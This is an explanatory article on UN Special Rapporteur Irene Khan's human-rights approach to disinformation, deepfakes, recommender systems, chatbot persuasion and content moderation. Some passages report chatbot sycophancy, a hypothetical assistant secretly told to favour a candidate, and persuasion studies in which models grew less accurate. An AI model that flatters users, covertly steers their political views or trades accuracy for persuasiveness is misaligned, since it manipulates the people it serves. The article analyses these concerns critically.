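# Irene Khan on generative AI, information integrity and human-rights-based AI regulation

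## Khan's UN role and the law of free expression

Irene Khan is a Bangladeshi lawyer and human rights advocate who was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from August 2020 until the summer of 2026. She argues that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and algorithmic curation (the automated choice and ranking of what each user sees) endanger elections, the press and people's freedom to form opinions. In her view, the right basis for regulating both is international human rights law, which most governments accepted long ago.

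Khan worked for the UN refugee agency for 21 years and then led Amnesty International as its Secretary General from 2001 to 2009, according to *Irene Khan*, her fellow profile at the Geneva Graduate Institute. She had joined the agency in 1980 and was its deputy director of international protection by 1999, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Irene Khan*. She therefore had experience both inside the UN and at an organisation that criticises governments when she became a UN special rapporteur. She was the first woman to hold that post in its 27 years, as The Daily Star's *Irene Khan made UN special rapporteur* (2020) noted.

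### What a Special Rapporteur can and cannot do

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints to report on one subject. Rapporteurs are not UN staff and draw no salary, according to UN News' *From ‘media deserts’ to the invisibility of women*. The free-expression mandate dates from 1993. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications* (2026), five senior figures, one from each regional group of states, interview candidates for the post and recommend a list. The Council's president then picks a name, and the Council approves it. States therefore choose the person who will criticise them, though the selection criteria include independence and impartiality.

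The holder monitors the right around the world, visits countries, makes recommendations to governments and reports to UN bodies. Much of the daily work is correspondence. In her first report to the Council, *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Khan (2021) cited letters from holders of the mandate to Germany, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, Malaysia and Singapore, each about a law on false or illegal content. Rapporteurs can also write to companies or address them publicly. In October 2026, a group of UN experts called on Meta to protect political expression during Brazil's elections (UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders, *Official Statements*, 2026). Rapporteurs also issue joint declarations with their counterparts at regional organisations. The UN rapporteur and the free-expression monitors for Europe, the Americas and Africa issued one in 2017 on "fake news" and propaganda.

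None of this is binding. A rapporteur cannot strike down a law, fine a company or enter a country without its government's agreement. Governments can also reject the findings. Visser (2025) recounts in *HRC59* that some delegations dismissed Khan's claims as biased and politically motivated when she presented her report on elections in June 2025. Governments' support can have just as little effect. After the debate on her final report, in June 2026, Khan observed that most governments in the Council had backed her and asked, "what are you going to do about it now?"

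The latest renewal of the rapporteur's mandate was a mixed result for a post that depends on being heard. In resolution 61/14, the UN Human Rights Council (2026) extended the mandate for three years and asked for an annual report to the Council. Canada and the Netherlands proposed the text, which passed without a vote, according to the United Nations' *61st regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). In a statement on humanrightsdefenders.blog, campaigners welcomed the extension but regretted that the resolution reduced the rapporteur's reporting to the General Assembly, where all UN members sit.

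On 8 July 2026 the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez as Khan's successor. Cabadas (2026) reported in *ONU designa a Leopoldo Maldonado como relator especial* that he was then regional director for Mexico and Central America at ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression. He inherits AI as a subject, because at the same session the Council asked the UN human rights office to consult the rapporteur on a study of AI's use in spreading disinformation, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026).

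### Article 19: opinion and expression

The organisation ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the provision on which Khan bases nearly all her arguments. It is Article 19 of both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have ratified it. In the Covenant's version, paragraph 1 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. Paragraph 2 protects the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. Paragraph 3 lets states restrict expression under strict conditions, but does not let them restrict opinion.

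Freedom of opinion is absolute. Khan says it includes the right to form an opinion by one's own reasoning, change it for any reason and keep it to oneself. A state may not punish a person for an opinion or coerce anyone into holding one.

Because the right is absolute, the definition of interference matters a great deal. People constantly influence one another's opinions, and Khan accepts that openness to many influences is part of a person's autonomy. But legal commentary had long treated indoctrination, brainwashing and the use of psychoactive drugs as forbidden manipulation. Khan argues that the digital equivalent is any technique that lets a government or company influence people's thinking without their knowledge or consent, such as powerful platform recommendations and microtargeting, which uses data about narrow groups to aim messages at them.

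That is a big step, because freedom of opinion is an absolute right, and if ordinary recommendation interfered with it, no state could allow recommendation for any reason. Khan relies here on the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad, who set the threshold at influence without consent that overwhelms a person's mental autonomy or manipulates their reasoning. In her chapter on the law, Khan states that such techniques contravene the right, but in her chapter on companies she writes only of "a real concern" that data collection and targeted advertising may violate it. The weaker version seems to me the more defensible reading of the law, and it leaves open the factual question of how strongly these systems influence people.

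Freedom of expression is broad but qualified. It covers ideas that shock, offend or disturb, and it also obliges states to publish information of public interest and to promote a variety of sources. A state that wants to restrict it has to pass what lawyers call the three-part test, which comes from paragraph 3:

1. A law must set out the restriction, clearly and precisely enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials cannot make it up as they go.
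2. The restriction must serve one of the aims that the Covenant lists: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It has to suit its aim, and no milder measure may be able to do the same job. The link between the speech and the harm matters here, and so does how severe and immediate the harm is.

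Internet shutdowns fail on the last point. Khan lists Belarus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Myanmar among the countries that cut access just before or during elections, ostensibly to stop disinformation. A shutdown also blocks everything else, including election news and attempts to check rumours. In her view, an electoral law against falsehoods about the integrity of the vote can be permissible if it is narrow, applies for a limited time and does not restrict political debate. Criminal penalties are disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases.

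Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to ban by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The ban need not be criminal. Khan points to the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide to the article, for deciding when incitement is grave enough for criminal law. It gives six factors: the context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. The factors do not include whether the speech is true.

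### Why falsehood alone is not enough

Truth is also not among the legitimate aims. A government may restrict a false statement because it ruins a reputation or endangers public health, but not merely because it is false. People have a right to ill-founded opinions, and to parody and satire. Older laws on defamation, consumer protection and fraud are consistent with this rule because each addresses a particular harm.

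Khan has practical reasons for holding to the rule. Disinformation has no agreed definition. The European Commission's definition depends on deception or economic gain, while the UN-backed Broadband Commission disregards intent. Khan uses the word for false information that someone spreads intentionally to cause serious social harm, and "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread unknowingly. Even with a settled definition, a post can change from disinformation to misinformation when someone shares it without knowing it is false.

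Governments have made heavy use of the vagueness. At least 17 states passed laws against problematic information about the pandemic in the year before her report. Singapore's law on online falsehoods defines a false statement partly as one that is false. Khan cites a Committee to Protect Journalists count showing that at least 34 journalists were in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, up from one in 2012. Courts in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe have found older false-news offences unconstitutional.

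The three-part test makes it hard to restrict speech that contributes to several of the harms Khan attributes to disinformation, such as polarisation and the loss of trust in institutions. These harms build up over many posts, and the test protects almost every one because hardly any single post causes them directly and immediately. Her evidence for the size of the problem is also thin, as she partly concedes. She cites research suggesting that only a small proportion of people encounter disinformation, and she relies largely on examples from submissions, 119 of them from civil society and academic bodies and three from companies. The causation is also unclear. She writes that disinformation destroys trust, but elsewhere that it is a consequence of broken trust and not the cause. Each could feed the other, but the remedy depends on which direction matters more.

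Khan wants to leave most false speech alone and change the conditions in which it spreads. She wants governments to release reliable information, support independent media and teach people to judge what they read, and she wants platforms to review business models that reward sensational content. In July 2021 she told the Council that "smart social media regulation" was among the antidotes (Scoop, 2021). She means rules on how companies operate and assess risk, not on which lawful speech they must remove.

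### What companies owe

Such rules matter because the Covenant binds only the states that ratify it and does not directly bind companies such as Meta and Google. Those states have a duty to make sure that businesses within their power do not interfere with people's rights. If a government neglects that duty, a user has no claim against the platform under the Covenant itself.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011, partly fill the gap. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and people whose rights a business has harmed should have access to a remedy. The central task for companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find, prevent and account for the harm they may do. For example, a platform with a recommendation system would assess how the system affects users' rights, change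 it where it does harm, and disclose what it found and did. The platform would also give users a way to complain and remedy any harm it had caused.

The Guiding Principles are a standard of conduct, not a treaty, so a company that ignores them breaks no international law. In 2021 Khan could not tell whether any large platform had reviewed its business model as part of its due diligence. Users also appeared to have no appeal when a platform labelled their posts or showed them to fewer people without notice. Due diligence becomes legally binding when a legislature writes it into statute. Khan saw promise in the European Union's Digital Services Act, then still a draft, which would require large platforms to review the risks of their services every year and submit to independent audits. She added that the regulator must be independent, because a government that controls it could use the same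 powers against its critics.

### Khan's main documents on AI and information

- April 2021: *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (A/HRC/47/25), report to the Human Rights Council.
- 2023: report to the General Assembly on gendered disinformation.
- June 2025: report to the Human Rights Council on freedom of expression and elections in the digital age.
- October 2025: Joint Declaration with the free-expression monitors of regional organisations.
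- June 2026: *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), final report to the Human Rights Council.

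## Deepfakes, elections and AI's influence on opinion

Khan's 2021 report on disinformation came out before chatbots and image generators were widely used. In June 2023, after they had become common, she joined other UN experts in a public warning about new technologies; APP's *New technologies need urgent oversight, robust transparency* lists her as a signatory. Most of the statement concerned spyware and biometric surveillance, but the experts also warned that generative AI enables the mass production of fake content that spreads disinformation and hate speech, according to UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation* (2023). They wanted rules requiring that people be told when they encounter synthetic media and that the public be informed about training data and models. They also objected that a small group of businesses and investors was driving development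 without adequate requirements for human rights due diligence.

The experts warned about the supply of fakes, which cheap production can increase. But fakes change an election result only if voters see them, believe them and vote differently, and the experts did not discuss those steps.

### Deepfakes of women

In August 2023 Khan reported to the General Assembly on gendered disinformation, which targets women and gender-nonconforming people to discredit them and drive them out of public life. Her report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2023), identifies it by falsity, malign intent and coordination. Attackers draw on existing stereotypes and use sexualised language and images. In a survey of 1,200 women journalists that she cites, 73 per cent had experienced online violence in the course of their work. The Inter-Parliamentary Union put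 the share of women members of parliament attacked online at 45 per cent in Africa and 58 per cent in Europe. These figures cover many kinds of online abuse, and Khan acknowledges that researchers often fail to separate disinformation from the rest.

Two years later, Khan (2025), in *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, listed deepfakes among the weapons that trolls and bots use against women in politics, along with fake stories, humiliating images and the publication of personal data. A sexualised deepfake can harm a candidate even when viewers know it is fake. She may, for example, leave politics to avoid another one. Doubts about whether deepfakes persuade voters therefore do not affect this part of Khan's case. It is also the easiest part to fit into the law, because the victim is identifiable and states may restrict expression to protect her rights and reputation.

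### What the elections report says about generative AI

In 2024 more than half of the world's voting-age population, in over 50 countries, went to the polls. Many people had expected a large number of AI fakes. In June 2025 Khan concluded that interference from generative AI "did not materialize to the extent anticipated", though she called it an emerging concern. She declined to generalise, because levels of digitalisation differ so much between countries. She also saw benefits in AI, which can help campaigns reach people and speed up fact-checking. Argentina's electoral authority, for example, ran a chatbot with Meta's support to answer voters' questions.

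Khan gave the subject three paragraphs of a 20-page report, plus scattered mentions, and promised to return to it. Her conclusions blame what she calls a perfect storm of polarised and increasingly authoritarian politics, platforms retreating from their safety commitments, and news media too weak to debunk lies. None of the seven conclusions mentions AI. The transcript in OHCHR's *Elections in the digital age* (2025) shows that when she introduced the report to journalists, she mentioned generative AI only as one reason platforms had cut staff and policies.

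Khan's most serious examples fit that ranking, since she attributes none of them to synthetic media. Donald Trump's false claims on social media about the 2020 election result encouraged extremists to invade the US Capitol, and five people died. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, online speech contributed to electoral violence that killed 19 people in 2023. In at least 21 countries in 2024, government agents and their supporters spread false or misleading stories to undermine trust in elections, manipulate online debate or drown out reliable information.

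Khan is more worried about the AI that ranks content. By her account, 78 per cent of the political content that TikTok recommended in one test before Germany's 2025 election, and 64 per cent on X, supported the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, which was polling below 25 per cent. The campaign group Global Witness ran the test, which measured what the platforms showed non-partisan users but not whether it changed anyone's opinion. A lopsided feed may also partly reflect how much a party's supporters post and how many people watch those posts, which is a different fault from a platform choosing to favour the party.

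### When influence becomes interference

In the same report Khan wrote that platforms' use of AI to choose content is changing how people form their views "in disturbing ways that are not fully understood". She was sure that manipulating people's thinking without their consent contravenes the absolute right to freedom of opinion, but unsure how far platforms' use of AI does this.

The fullest version of the argument is in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which Khan adopted in October 2025 with her counterparts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and at the regional bodies for the Americas and Africa. It goes roughly like this:

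1. Recommender systems and other curation tools decide much of what people see, and users cannot observe how they do it.
2. These systems can adapt to the individual. A chatbot can go further than microtargeting, because it answers back and can use a person's habits to steer what they see over time.
3. Chatbots can also engage in what the four monitors call "sycophancy", which means mirroring a user's beliefs and producing persuasive or flattering answers.
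4. People who do not know that a system is steering them have not consented to it.
5. International law protects the forming of opinions absolutely, so no public benefit can justify non-consensual manipulation.

Since the last step allows no exceptions, the argument depends on which kinds of influence count as interference. Lack of consent cannot be enough by itself, because ordinary editing and advertising would then count too. Newspaper readers do not know why an editor put one story on the front page and buried another, and few people could say which advertisements have swayed them. The monitors add the further condition that AI intrudes on the right where it "undermines human autonomy or creativity". This is looser than the threshold Khan relied on in 2021, which required the influence to overwhelm a person's autonomy or manipulate their reasoning. Creativity in particular seems out of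 place, since someone who lets a chatbot write all her letters may lose a skill without forming any new opinion.

A campaign chatbot that discloses whom it works for and argues from accurate facts is lawful persuasion, however effective it is. If the owner of a general-purpose assistant that users take to be neutral secretly instructs it to favour one candidate, that looks much more like interference, because users would discount the advice if they knew about the instruction. A feed ranked for engagement is harder to classify, because the company hides its method but wants attention and may not care what anyone believes. Flattery is harder still, since it reinforces what users already think and many of them enjoy it. The monitors discuss flattery under access to information but leave it out of their passage on freedom of opinion. They also do not specify where in this range the prohibition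 begins, which a regulator would need to know.

By June 2026 Khan was describing the facts much less cautiously. She told journalists that the public "no longer even control their own freedom of opinion", according to the transcript in the UN's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*. The day before, she had told the Council that people were less able to think for themselves when their sources of information were "polluted by hate and lies", as quoted in Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026). Pollution and covert steering are different mechanisms, though, because a person surrounded by lies may still reason well and need only better information, while someone whose reasoning a system has bypassed needs protection from that system.

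### Chatbots, children and the news

The opinion argument is more convincing for children, whose judgement is still forming. In her final report Khan warned of chatbots that can form manipulative relationships with children, and of tools that can generate sexualised content involving minors, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. A month earlier, she and the regional monitors had made a similar case in a declaration about children, the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026), writing that over-reliance on chatbots for advice and companionship may distort a child's view of relationships and reality. They inferred this risk and offered no measurement of it. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) also treats conversational AI as a distinct and heightened risk for children, and notes that few jurisdictions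 have rules specific to chatbots.

An AI companion that a child talks to every day for a year has far more opportunity to shape the child's beliefs than any political advertisement. Sexualised images of children are a separate matter because, as with deepfakes of women, the violation is complete once someone makes the image, whatever anyone believes about it.

Khan told journalists that a social media ban for under-16s would not work on teenagers and would cut them off from their main source of information. She said governments should instead compel companies to make their services safe. Her evidence that bans fail was mostly an appeal to what every parent of a teenager knows, but her objection that a ban restricts children's own right to information does not depend on whether bans work.

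Her other late addition concerns the news. Khan's final report describes AI summaries and platform algorithms as diverting audiences from news publishers at a time when media organisations in more than 160 countries are struggling financially. A publisher with a free website earns money by showing advertisements to visitors. If a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, many readers never visit the site, so the publisher loses revenue and can pay for less reporting. Over time, the summaries have less original journalism to draw on. The monitors had added in October 2025 that AI companies often trained their tools on news content without consent or payment.

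Evidence for the first link is fairly good. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1 per cent of the time. The gap is large, although the comparison is not an experiment and the questions that trigger summaries may need fewer clicks anyway.

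The later links are harder to pin on AI, because local news was in decline long before. In 2025 Khan attributed the loss of small American outlets largely to capture by large media companies. Direct use of chatbots for news is also still limited to a "small but growing share" of the public, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026). Search summaries reach many more people, including those who never chose to ask an AI. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) is also concerned that AI systems that select and rephrase the news often obscure its source. This bears on opinion as well as revenue, because readers who cannot see the source cannot easily judge its reliability.

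### How much AI changes minds

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the sceptics' case early, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that a greater quantity of misinformation from AI would meet little extra demand, because most people see few falsehoods and the minority who seek them out already have plenty. They did not expect more realistic fakes to matter much, since propagandists could already doctor pictures and crude material often served them well enough. They also doubted the power of personalised messages, because research on targeted political advertising had found limited effects and a tailored message still has to reach its target. Khan's own material illustrates this last point. She reports that India's ruling party operated at least 5 million WhatsApp groups to spread its messages. A text generator does not provide that kind of distribution network.

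Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked fears about election deepfakes against the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in a database compiled by the magazine WIRED and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI at modest cost. They also cited a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which crude, conventionally edited fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

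This is good evidence about 2024 and is consistent with what Khan conceded a few months later, but it is weaker as a forecast. A database built from press coverage misses whatever journalists did not notice, especially in private messaging groups, and image and video generators have improved a great deal since. It also provides little evidence about ranking or about chatbots that argue with users.

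Experiments suggest that feed ranking has modest effects on political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), using a browser extension during the 2024 campaign to show X users more or fewer posts hostile to the other party. Within ten days, users' feelings towards that party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. So ranking can change political feelings, and a company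 could do it on purpose. Neither experiment comes close to showing that the public has lost control of its opinions, though both were too short to measure the effect of ten years on the same feed.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, changed people's views about 40 per cent more than a written message by the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

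Their findings on what made a chatbot persuasive complicate part of Khan's argument. Personalisation is central to the monitors' account of manipulation, but tailoring the case to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions to the model by as much as 27 per cent. Both worked largely by adding more factual claims to the conversation. Honest persuaders also give people reasons and evidence, so it is hard to say that this bypasses reason. But when the researchers checked 466,769 of the claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who hears twenty claims in ten minutes cannot check them all, and may reason carefully from several that are false.

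Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). They assigned participants to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, with 2,306 Americans taking part before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections in 2025. In the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier experiments had found for video advertisements. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. Here too the chatbots relied on facts and evidence, and they persuaded less when the researchers stopped them from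 using any.

These results support Khan's claim that interactive AI can sway political views, and they weaken the sceptics' case about chatbots. They do not show how many votes would change. A voter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part and heard only one side. During a campaign, both sides can run chatbots, and most people have no reason to talk to either. Those who do may mostly be supporters already. Hackenburg's team measured agreement on issues, which is even less direct evidence of how people would vote.

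Lin's team also told participants that they were talking to an AI, so they mostly measured open persuasion, which freedom of expression protects. Khan's absolute prohibition concerns hidden persuasion, such as by an assistant secretly instructed to favour a candidate. Its users might be easier to persuade because they would not be on their guard, but these experiments do not test that.

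## Content moderation and regulation under human rights law

Platforms also use AI to moderate posts. Programs called classifiers score each post by how likely it is to break a rule, and platforms remove or hide posts that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent posts. In her 2025 elections report, Khan wrote that most moderation decisions are automated, which is one reason platforms remove too much. She also criticised platforms for cutting back on moderation. These two criticisms can seem contradictory, because the simplest way to avoid wrongful removals is to remove less.

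### Errors in both directions

Khan says automated systems handle context badly, especially in political speech, posts by minorities and languages other than English. She cites complaints that platforms overlook abuse of Black and Asian-American women while over-moderating what those women write.

David Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services using about five million queries. The services often treated a word for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hatred. They missed hate speech in coded language and wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by the targeted group and replies that opposed hatred. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Khan's two complaints are still compatible, because better classifiers and reviewers who know the language and the local politics can reduce both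 kinds.

In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. Kaplan was defending a decision to moderate less, so he had a reason to stress the errors. But he counted a removal as a mistake only if the content had not broken Meta's rules, which leaves out any removals made under rules that were themselves too broad.

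### The 2025 rollbacks

Kaplan's post accompanied Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers, starting in the United States, with "community notes" that users write and rate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained of political bias and too much censorship, according to UN Geneva (2025). Meta also limited its automated moderation to severe violations such as terrorism. An opinion article carried by UNIS Vienna, a UN information service, predicted that this change would lead to far more hateful content.

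Meta's decision to cut back its automated filters partly addresses Khan's complaint about automated moderation. Her strongest objection is to how Meta made the decision. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, noted that the company had skipped the human rights due diligence its own policy required. The Board wanted Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world. Khan adds that Meta designed the fact-checking change for the American market, although its programme relied on local partners in many countries. If Meta had done the assessment, it might still have cut back the filters, but it would have known where it most needed to hire people.

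Khan is less convincing when she treats platforms' retreat from content moderation as a failure in itself. She writes that X has "retreated totally" from moderation under Elon Musk, yet X reported suspending more than five million accounts in the first half of 2024. She also criticises YouTube for dropping its limits on false claims about the 2020 American election. As she describes the law, a state could not ban such claims merely because they are false. A platform may choose to remove them, but she does not explain why respect for human rights would require it to.

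Outsiders can no longer easily measure the results of these changes. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow political posts, and its replacement effectively excludes journalists and independent researchers. X made its data prohibitively expensive.

### Khan's programme for regulation

Khan raised these concerns with the General Assembly's human rights committee on 22 October 2025. She told delegates that many governments were using their influence over platforms to silence criticism rather than to hold the companies accountable, according to the Order of Malta's *Theresa Bulfon, Diplomatic Trainee, Addressed the Third Committee on Freedom of Expression* (2025). She urged states, and EU members in particular, to stay firm.

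Two days later she adopted the Joint Declaration on AI, her most detailed programme on the subject, with the OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media and the free-expression rapporteurs of the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

The four monitors ask states to require human rights due diligence at every stage of an AI system, from design and training to deployment, with independent scrutiny. For example, a developer might test whether a chatbot's answers favour one party before releasing it, repeat the test after each update and publish the results. The monitors also ask states to make due diligence a condition of buying AI or partnering with AI companies.

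Companies should explain how they use AI to moderate and rank content, and should decide appeals within a fixed time. Users should be able to get a review with human oversight when a case depends on context or the penalty is severe. This demand is modest because it does not guarantee a human decision in every case, which would be very hard to provide at Meta's volume, and because "oversight" could mean little more than a person approving the machine's answer. The monitors also leave users free to go to court. They ask investors to examine the human rights record of AI projects before funding them, and to refuse money to those without adequate safeguards.

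Some of these demands conflict. The monitors want rules on training data based on consent and compensation, which would help news publishers, but they also want a less concentrated AI market and support for models in minority languages. Google can afford licences that a small developer cannot, so a strict payment rule could entrench the largest companies unless it came with cheap collective licensing or public funding.

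The declaration's preamble affirms that AI cannot claim human rights, so a developer could not defend a chatbot's output by appealing to the chatbot's own freedom of expression. The practical effect is limited because people still have the right to receive information. In a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, not on any right of the chatbot.

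In her final report, dated 11 June 2026 according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, Khan argued that governments and a few technology companies increasingly share interests and are together producing a "crisis of expression". She sees no gap in international human rights law. Media Rights Agenda quoted her as saying that "the political will and collective strength" to act on it are missing.

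Khan's remedies include independent regulators, stronger data protection and mandatory due diligence. She also wants interoperability, which lets users of one service communicate with users of another, and data portability, which lets users take their data when they leave. Someone who dislikes a platform's moderation may stay because their friends are there. If they could leave and keep those contacts, the platform would have more reason to treat them well. But a network of many small services also has many moderators, some with no money for lawyers, translators or appeals.

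According to the UN transcript, Khan told journalists that breaking the monopoly must be a priority, because a single digital company has more revenue than the GDP of 130 countries. Comparing revenue with GDP makes companies look larger than they are, because revenue is everything a company takes in from customers, while GDP counts only value added, which excludes the cost of inputs bought from others. A shop that buys goods for $90 and sells them for $100 has revenue of $100 but adds at most $10 of value.

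Governments' ability to regulate these companies depends on more than relative size. Khan's elections report describes how TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and improved its labelling of political accounts before Romania's rerun election in May 2025, while the European Commission was investigating the company. The annulled first vote had also embarrassed TikTok, so the investigation may not be the only reason for these changes. Still, a regulator overseeing a large market seems able to change how companies behave. A small country acting alone has much less leverage, which is why Khan wants states to form coalitions.

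### Age bans

Khan objects to regulation that restricts users when the fault lies with the product. Australia has barred under-16s from major social media platforms, and by June 2026 Britain had announced a ban and the EU was considering one. In her final report, Khan warned that blanket bans may be ineffective, disproportionate and discriminatory.

A ban also affects adults, because a platform that must exclude children has to check everyone's age. It may ask for identity documents, scan faces or infer age from behaviour. The first two methods make it harder to speak anonymously, and Khan separately worries about states' use of digital identification systems.

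Supporters of bans can reply that age limits on alcohol do some good even though teenagers get around them, and that companies have had years to make their products safer. This is a fair answer to the claim that bans do not work, but it does not show that a total ban is the least restrictive measure that would work. A government could instead forbid particular features for children, such as companion chatbots or endless feeds, and let them keep access to news and political discussion.

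### Testing a ban on election deepfakes

California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes show how the three-part test applies to real legislation. Khan has not ruled on these laws, so the analysis below uses her standard but is not her own.

One law, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing materially deceptive content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment in the 120 days before an election. For candidates, it covered fakes reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It allowed parody only with a label. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a valid report.

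1. **Legality.** The laws defined deceptive content fairly closely, as media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Harm to "electoral prospects" is much vaguer. Almost any effective attack on a candidate could cause it, so a speaker cannot easily tell in advance which fakes are illegal.
2. **Legitimate aim.** A state may protect a candidate's reputation and the rights of voters. Protecting a candidate's chances of winning is not on the Covenant's list.
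3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The time limit counts in the laws' favour, as does the requirement of malice. Against them, evidence that deepfakes have changed election results is thin, and a candidate can often rebut a fake quickly. The parody label had to be so large that it could cover the whole picture. The removal duty also gave platforms a reason to delete doubtful posts, since a wrongful deletion carried no comparable penalty.

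The strongest case for a ban concerns fakes about how to vote. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Such calls do direct and immediate harm, and a correction may come too late. Khan describes a similar harm in Mexico, where disinformation left many voters unsure how to mark their ballots. The broader ban on fakes that damage a candidate would probably fail her test, but a short law against knowingly deceiving people about voting procedures would probably pass, and it would not need to mention AI.

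Judge John Mendez, a federal judge in California, ruled against both laws in August 2025, in cases brought by the maker of a parody Kamala Harris video, by X and by others. He found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it restricted speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive options. That reasoning is close to the necessity test. He rejected AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. International human rights law provides no such blanket immunity, so the legality of a similar duty in another country would depend on whether it was proportionate.

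### Whether the law can guide a platform

Someone else could apply the same three steps to AB 2839 and uphold it by giving more weight to voters' right to accurate information. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made this kind of objection to Khan's whole approach in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021). She argued that human rights law is too indeterminate to settle most hard moderation cases, and that no court exists to decide them for platforms. Governments punish speakers, but platforms can also label a post, reduce its reach or slow its sharing, and the case law offers little guidance on those choices. Douek also worried that companies could gain legitimacy by using the language of human rights while continuing to do as they liked.

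The Oversight Board's record supports both sides. The Board applies human rights standards to particular posts and publishes its reasons, which makes later decisions somewhat more predictable. For example, it admonished Facebook for failing to act on a Brazilian general's posts during the 2022 election. But Meta refused when the Board told it to suspend the account of Cambodia's prime minister, who was threatening opponents with violence. Because Meta can reject the Board's rulings, they do not bind it as law ordinarily would.

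Douek's objection is much weaker against the procedural half of Khan's programme. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a post is incitement, but whether Meta assessed the effects of its 2025 changes before making them is a question of fact. So is whether it told a user why it removed a post, or answered an appeal on time. The law can settle much of how a platform should decide, even where it leaves the decision itself open. Companies could still produce long assessments and change nothing, so much depends on outside scrutiny and on regulators' power to order changes.

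### The dispute with Washington

The US government rejects the direction of this programme. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship of online speech. His administration then treated foreign rules for platforms as censorship of Americans. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he held responsible for such censorship. In July, Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Brazil's orders to American social media companies and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

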